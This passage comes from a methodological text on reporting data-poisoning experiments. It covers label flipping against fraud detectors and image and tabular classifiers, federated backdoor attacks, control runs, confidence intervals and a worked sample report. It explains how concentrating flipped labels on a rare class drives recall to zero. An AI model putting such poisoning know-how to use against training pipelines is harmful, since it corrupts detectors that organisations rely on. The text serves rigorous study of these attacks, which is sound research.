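A poisoning experiment should report the poisoning rate, the within-class flip rate and the number of flipped labels. The poisoning rate indicates how hard the flips are to find, and the within-class flip rate indicates how strongly they affect the rare class. The number of flipped labels shows how much correctly labelled data remains at a given within-class rate. At 40%, 40 flipped labels leave 60 correctly labelled frauds, while 4,000 leave 6,000, from which a model can learn far more. Readers can also use the number to catch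 mistakes, such as the 192 flipped trucks in a training set that held only about 182 trucks.

A poisoning experiment should report the number of cases in each class for the training, validation and test sets. Readers can use the test counts to work out how far accuracy could fall, how uncertain the measured recall is and what precision would be at another class ratio.

A poisoning study should report the decision threshold separately. Arp and colleagues warn against tuning it on the test data, which makes results look better than they would be in practice, and recommend using a separate validation set. The study also has to specify whether the developer recalculates the threshold after the attack. With 40 random flips, a threshold fixed at 0.5 gives a recall of zero, while a threshold equal to the observed base rate gives 0.80. If the developer recalculates it, the study should apply the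 same rule to the clean and poisoned models and use only the labels the developer would have.

Federated experiments should also report how many clients are malicious, how many source-class examples they hold and how the server selects clients. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) criticises studies in which malicious clients make up a fixed share of the participants in every round or attack for several rounds in a row. If the server picks a tenth of the clients at random each round, a given client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in five particular consecutive rounds.

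### Control runs

The most important control is the clean model. It should have the same data split, random seeds and threshold rule as the poisoned model, and differ only in the flipped labels. In a federated experiment, the clients that are malicious in the poisoned run should also take part in the clean run, with their correct labels. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the attack with the effect of losing those clients' data.

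Another useful control is to flip the same number of labels at random across the whole training set. In the fraud example, 40 random flips would on average change the labels of 0.4 frauds and 39.6 legitimate payments, and the model would make the same decisions as before. The damage from the attack therefore comes from concentrating the flips on one class. If the attacker also uses the features to choose examples, the control should be random flips within the same class. Twenty chosen flips reduce recall to zero, while flipping 20 fraud labels at random would typically leave it at 0.32.

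A less common control deletes the examples instead of relabelling them. Relabelling a fraud removes a correct example and adds a wrong one, while deletion only removes the correct one. If each group loses its expected share, the results in the fraud example are as follows.

| Training frauds affected | Recall if relabelled | Recall if deleted |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.32 |

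In group B, for instance, deleting 30% of the frauds leaves 33.6 frauds among 65.6 payments, or 51%, and the model still flags the group. Relabelling them instead leaves 33.6 among 80, or 42%. The deletion control would have tested Dahme's suggestion that too few correctly labelled trucks remained for the network to learn the class. If a network trained without those 48 trucks still recognised trucks well, the wrong labels would be the cause rather than the shortage of correct ones.

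### Results

The main result to report is a pair of confusion matrices, one for the clean model and one for the poisoned model, on test labels that the attacker couldn't change. They should contain counts, because percentages don't show how many rare cases there were. Readers can then calculate accuracy, balanced accuracy, the Matthews correlation coefficient and whichever version of F1 they prefer. With many classes, the full matrices can go in an appendix, and the main text should give precision and recall for each class. Khan and colleagues also recommend per-class results when the classes are unequal in size.

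A poisoning experiment should report the attack success rate alongside the same rate for the clean model. In the *SeCTIS* experiment, more than two thirds of the apparent success rate was present without an attack.

A confusion matrix describes only one threshold, so researchers should also report a ranking metric, either AUC-ROC or average precision, and choose which one before they see the results. Using this metric with recall distinguishes a shifted threshold, which a developer can correct, from a damaged ranking. Recall at a fixed operating point shows how much detection of the rare class an organisation would lose in practice, as long as the operating point matches how it uses the model.

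For federated training, the study should plot source-class recall after every round and state the final and worst values, because an average over rounds can hide a failure at the end. Chen and colleagues also propose reporting the mean and spread of attack success over the last 10% of rounds, along with the model's accuracy on its main task over the same rounds, because an attack that visibly ruins the model is easy to notice. In their experiments, one backdoor attack on a dataset of shopping records reached a high success rate with a certain share of malicious clients, but main-task accuracy collapsed at that same share.

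Reporting the spread along with the mean is better than reporting the mean alone. If one round in five fails in the fraud example, mean recall is 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.32, far too large for a stable model. Neither number describes the model the bank receives, so the final value is still necessary. The published formula also contains a small error. For 200 rounds, it adds 21 values but divides by 20, so a constant success rate of 100% would come out as 105%.

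### How few rare cases limit the result

The uncertainty of measured recall depends on the number of rare-class test cases, so adding a million legitimate payments to the test set would not make the estimate of fraud recall more certain.

The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, expresses this uncertainty. If a model catches a share r of n rare cases, the 95% interval contains every true recall R that satisfies

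|r − R| ≤ 1.96 × √(R × (1 − R) / n).

The interval contains the values of R for which the measured result would not be surprising. The table below shows the interval for a detector that catches 20% of the rare test cases and for one that catches none.

| Rare test cases | 20% caught | None caught |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 6% to 51% | 0% to 28% |
| 100 | 13% to 29% | 0% to 4% |
| 1,000 | 18% to 23% | 0% to 0.4% |

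With ten fraud cases, a measured recall of 20% is compatible with a detector that catches almost no fraud and with one that still catches half of it. A detector that misses all ten cases could have a true recall of 28%.

A more familiar interval, r ± 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n), works poorly here. If the classifier catches two of ten frauds, the interval runs from −5% to 45%. If it catches none of 100, the interval has zero width, as if the true recall were certain to be zero.

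The same method applies to attack success rates. In Dahme's second attack, the network classified 37 of 39 test trucks as cars, which gives an interval of 83% to 99%. In the first attack, it did so in 112 of 117 cases over three training runs. Treating these as 117 separate trucks would give an interval of 90% to 98%. If all three runs used the same 39 trucks, this interval is too narrow, because testing one truck three times gives less information than testing three different trucks once each.

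### Seeds and the draw of the flips

The Wilson interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling the frauds in the test set. Results also vary when researchers retrain the model with a different seed, and adding test cases does not reduce this variation.

Suppose the choice of test frauds gives recall a standard error of 0.04, and retraining adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.03. The combined standard error is √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05 for one run and √(0.04² + 0.03² / 10) ≈ 0.041 for the mean of ten runs. Even a thousand runs would not bring it below 0.04, because they would all use the same test frauds. A study that reports "0.80 ± 0.03 over ten seeds" should therefore state that the ±0.03 covers only variation from retraining, and give the number of rare test cases separately.

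Results also vary with the random choice of which labels to flip. The tables for the fraud example assume that each group loses exactly its expected share of frauds, but in a real draw some groups lose more and others less. The model flags group A only if at least 21 of its 32 frauds keep their labels.

| Random fraud flips | Recall 0.32 | Recall 0 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 81% of draws | 19% of draws |
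| 40 | 29% of draws | 71% of draws |

Researchers who made one independent draw for each attack would conclude about 5% of the time that 30 flips do more damage than 40. They can avoid this by keeping the same 30 flips in the larger attack and adding ten more. They should still repeat the draw several times and list the result of every run, because the mean after 30 flips, 0.26, would not represent any single run.

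### Comparing the two models case by case

The clean and poisoned models are tested on the same cases, so their errors are correlated. A fraud that is hard for one model to detect is usually hard for the other. Comparing the models case by case removes much of the uncertainty they share.

The comparison needs two counts. Let b be the number of frauds that only the clean model catches and c the number that only the poisoned model catches. With n test frauds,

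loss of recall = (b − c) / n,

standard error of the loss = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

The attack on refund frauds shows how much this can help. It lowers fraud recall from 80% to 72%, because the model misses eight refund frauds that it used to catch and catches no new ones. If the two recalls are treated as results from separate test sets, the standard error of the 0.08 loss is 0.060, so the loss could easily be chance. The case-by-case formula gives a standard error of 0.027. An exact test is better with counts this small. If the attack had made no difference, each of the eight frauds whose result changed would have been equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The probability that all eight would go the same way is then 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%.

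This calculation shows that the two models differ, but not that the flipped labels caused the difference. Two clean models trained with different seeds could each catch 80 frauds without catching the same 80. To separate the attack's effect from ordinary variation between training runs, the researchers have to train several pairs of models, each pair with its own seed.

Suppose a bank does this with five seeds and gets the following recalls.

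| Seed | Clean | Poisoned | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

The mean loss is 0.08. Treating the two columns as unrelated gives a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.12, while using the five paired differences gives 0.07 to 0.09. Pairing narrows the interval this much because seeds that produce a good clean model also produce a good poisoned one. This relationship may be weaker in real networks, since a small change in the data can alter the course of training even with the same seed. Pairing then helps little, but it also does little harm. Both intervals apply only to these 100 test frauds.

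### A worked design

Alparslan's experiment with mislabelled copies of target rows follows many of these principles. Much of its design also applies to experiments on ordinary label flipping, although the attack is different.

Every attack had a matching control that put a copy of the target row in the same place with the true label, so any difference between the two must come from the label. A single true-label copy corrected most of the predictions that had been wrong without an attack, 79% for TabICL and 84% for TabPFN. Copies therefore strongly shift the prediction toward whichever label they carry. Each larger attack kept the copies from the one before and added more.

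Alparslan counted a success only if the model had classified the target row correctly without the attack. Of 1,480 target rows, 1,307 qualified for TabICL and 1,316 for TabPFN. Applying the same rule to the fraud model after 30 flips lowers the success rate from 68% to 60%.

When a study retrains the model, this rule can count ordinary differences between training runs as attack successes. If two clean models each catch 80 frauds, and each catches six that the other misses, switching from one to the other would give a success rate of 7.5% without any poisoning. A study that uses this rule should therefore calculate the same rate for a retrained clean model.

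The statistics treat each dataset as one observation because the target rows within a dataset are not independent. TabICL's success rate with one mislabelled copy varied from 0% to 100% across datasets, with a standard deviation of 34 points, so the mean of 53% has a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 66%. Treating all 1,307 rows as independent would wrongly narrow the interval to about 50% to 56%. Even the wider interval doesn't apply to tables in general. Alparslan collected 32 datasets, excluded two on which the models performed poorly without an attack, and notes that the remaining datasets are not a sample from a defined population.

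The experiment provides less evidence about rare classes. Its credit-card dataset has a minority class of 0.2%, and each of the five test sets contained one minority case. The dataset therefore supplied only five rare-class targets, compared with 25 from the common class. Even if an attack reversed all five, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from 57% to 100%. TabPFN classified only 27 of the 30 targets correctly before the attack, so as few as two of the rare-class targets may have counted.

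AUC on the remaining rows has the same problem. In this dataset it depends on one positive case. If that case is the target, no positives remain and AUC is undefined. The average AUC over all 30 datasets barely changed, but in single tests on three datasets with small minority classes, AUC changed by up to 0.089.

The success rates also combine the two classes. In the 13 datasets with a clearly smaller class, TabICL correctly classified 77% of the minority targets (234 of 305) and 98% of the majority targets before the attack. The minority class therefore counts for less in the success rate than in the original selection of targets. Reporting a separate rate for each class would show whether predictions for rare cases are easier to reverse.

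### What existing guidance covers

Arp and colleagues give advice for machine learning in security as a whole. They reviewed 30 papers from four leading conferences and found at least three of their ten pitfalls in every one. More than half of the papers used unsuitable performance metrics to some extent. Of the 49 authors who answered a survey about the findings, 62% said that unsuitable metrics were easy to avoid.

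One of their experiments, which involved no poisoning, shows how someone relying on accuracy could miss a large drop in recall. They trained a detector on 10,000 harmless Android apps and 1,000 malicious ones. When they took the malicious apps from the official app store instead of Chinese app stores, recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846, while accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980.

For rare events, Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision, recall and precision-recall curves, and discussing false alarms in relation to the size of the common class. If the test set contains an unrealistically large share of attacks, they prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, although this coefficient also depends on the class ratio. They consider AUC-ROC useful for comparing detectors and suggest limiting it to false positive rates that an organisation could tolerate.

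Benchmarks of poisoning attacks don't always report recall and precision for individual classes. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 attacks and 17 defences in federated learning, using two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data, for a total of 2,040 settings. It reports accuracy and attack success rate, but neither of these per-class measures. Both datasets have classes of nearly equal size, so the benchmark doesn't test a rare class.

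The paper also lacks a clean baseline for the success rates. On CIFAR-10, label flipping had an average success rate of 9.1% across the defences, and the models' average accuracy without an attack was 71.2%. If their errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the models would put about 3% of any class into a given wrong class without an attack. The rate would be higher for pairs of classes that look alike. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the 9.1% comes from the attack. The paper doesn't mention repeated seeds or give intervals either.

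Zhang and colleagues combine their two metrics into one score for each defence:

defence score = (accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack) + 1 − attack success rate.

A perfect defence would score 2, but the clean fraud model would score only 1.80 because it misses 20% of frauds. After 40 flips the score is 0.996, all of it from the accuracy term. A reader who saw only a score of about 1 couldn't tell whether the model had lost its accuracy or stopped detecting fraud.

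Parts of the protocol are therefore established advice: a precise threat model, a threshold chosen without the test data, per-class results for unequal classes, and precision interpreted in light of the class ratio. Chen and colleagues also argue for measuring stability over rounds. The intervals and paired comparisons are ordinary statistics. Other items follow from the label-flipping calculations in this and earlier sections: reporting both flip rates and the number of flips, reporting a ranking metric together with recall at the actual threshold, subtracting the clean success rate, and repeating the draw of the flips. The deletion control also follows from these calculations, but no published label-flipping study discussed here uses it, so its practical value is less certain.

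### A completed report for the fraud example

The design fits in a short table.

| Item | Fraud example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Make the detector miss fraud of any kind |
| Attacker's access | Training labels only; no access to features or test labels |
| Direction of flips | Fraud to legitimate, drawn at random from all frauds |
| Number of flips | 30 or 40 |
| Poisoning rate | 0.3% or 0.4% |
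| Within-class flip rate | 30% or 40% |
| Training set before the attack | 100 frauds, 9,900 legitimate payments |
| Validation set | None |
| Test set | 100 frauds, 9,900 legitimate payments |
| Decision threshold | 0.5 for every model, fixed in advance |
| Training rounds | Not applicable, as training is centralised |

Every row except the last assumes that each group loses its expected share of frauds. Brackets contain 95% Wilson intervals.

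| Result | Clean | 30 flips | 40 flips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True positives | 80 | 32 | 0 |
| False positives | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| False negatives | 20 | 68 | 100 |
| True negatives | 9,860 | 9,892 | 9,900 |
| Fraud recall | 0.80 (0.71–0.87) | 0.32 (0.24–0.42) | 0 (0–0.04) |
| Fraud precision | 0.667 (0.578–0.745) | 0.800 (0.652–0.895) | undefined |
| Legitimate recall | 0.996 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Legitimate precision | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
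| Attack success rate | 20% | 68% | 100% |
| Frauds lost / gained against clean model | – | 48 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| AUC-ROC | 0.898 | 0.898 | 0.898 |
| Recall at 120 alerts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall, same number of flips across all labels | – | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall, same frauds deleted | – | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Recall over repeated draws | – | 0.32 in 81%, 0 in 19% | 0 in 71%, 0.32 in 29% |

The model in this example learns probabilities exactly, so its results do not vary between seeds. A study with a real model would also report recall for each seed.

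### A minimum for small studies

A student project or a short paper may have room for only a few lines. The following items are enough for readers to calculate most of the rest:

- the number of flipped labels, their direction, how the attacker chose them, and the size of the source class in the training set;
- the threshold and how the researchers set it;
- the confusion matrices of the clean and poisoned models, as counts, on test labels that the attacker couldn't change;
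- AUC-ROC or average precision for both models;
- the source-class recall of every run, listed individually if there are only a few;
- for federated training, the final and worst recall over the rounds.

Here is a sample report for one run of the fraud example. The attacker relabelled 40 randomly chosen frauds out of 100 in the training set as legitimate, and the threshold stayed at 0.5. On a clean test set of 100 frauds and 9,900 legitimate payments, the detector's correct alerts fell from 80 to 0 and its false alarms from 40 to 0. AUC-ROC was 0.898 before and after the attack.
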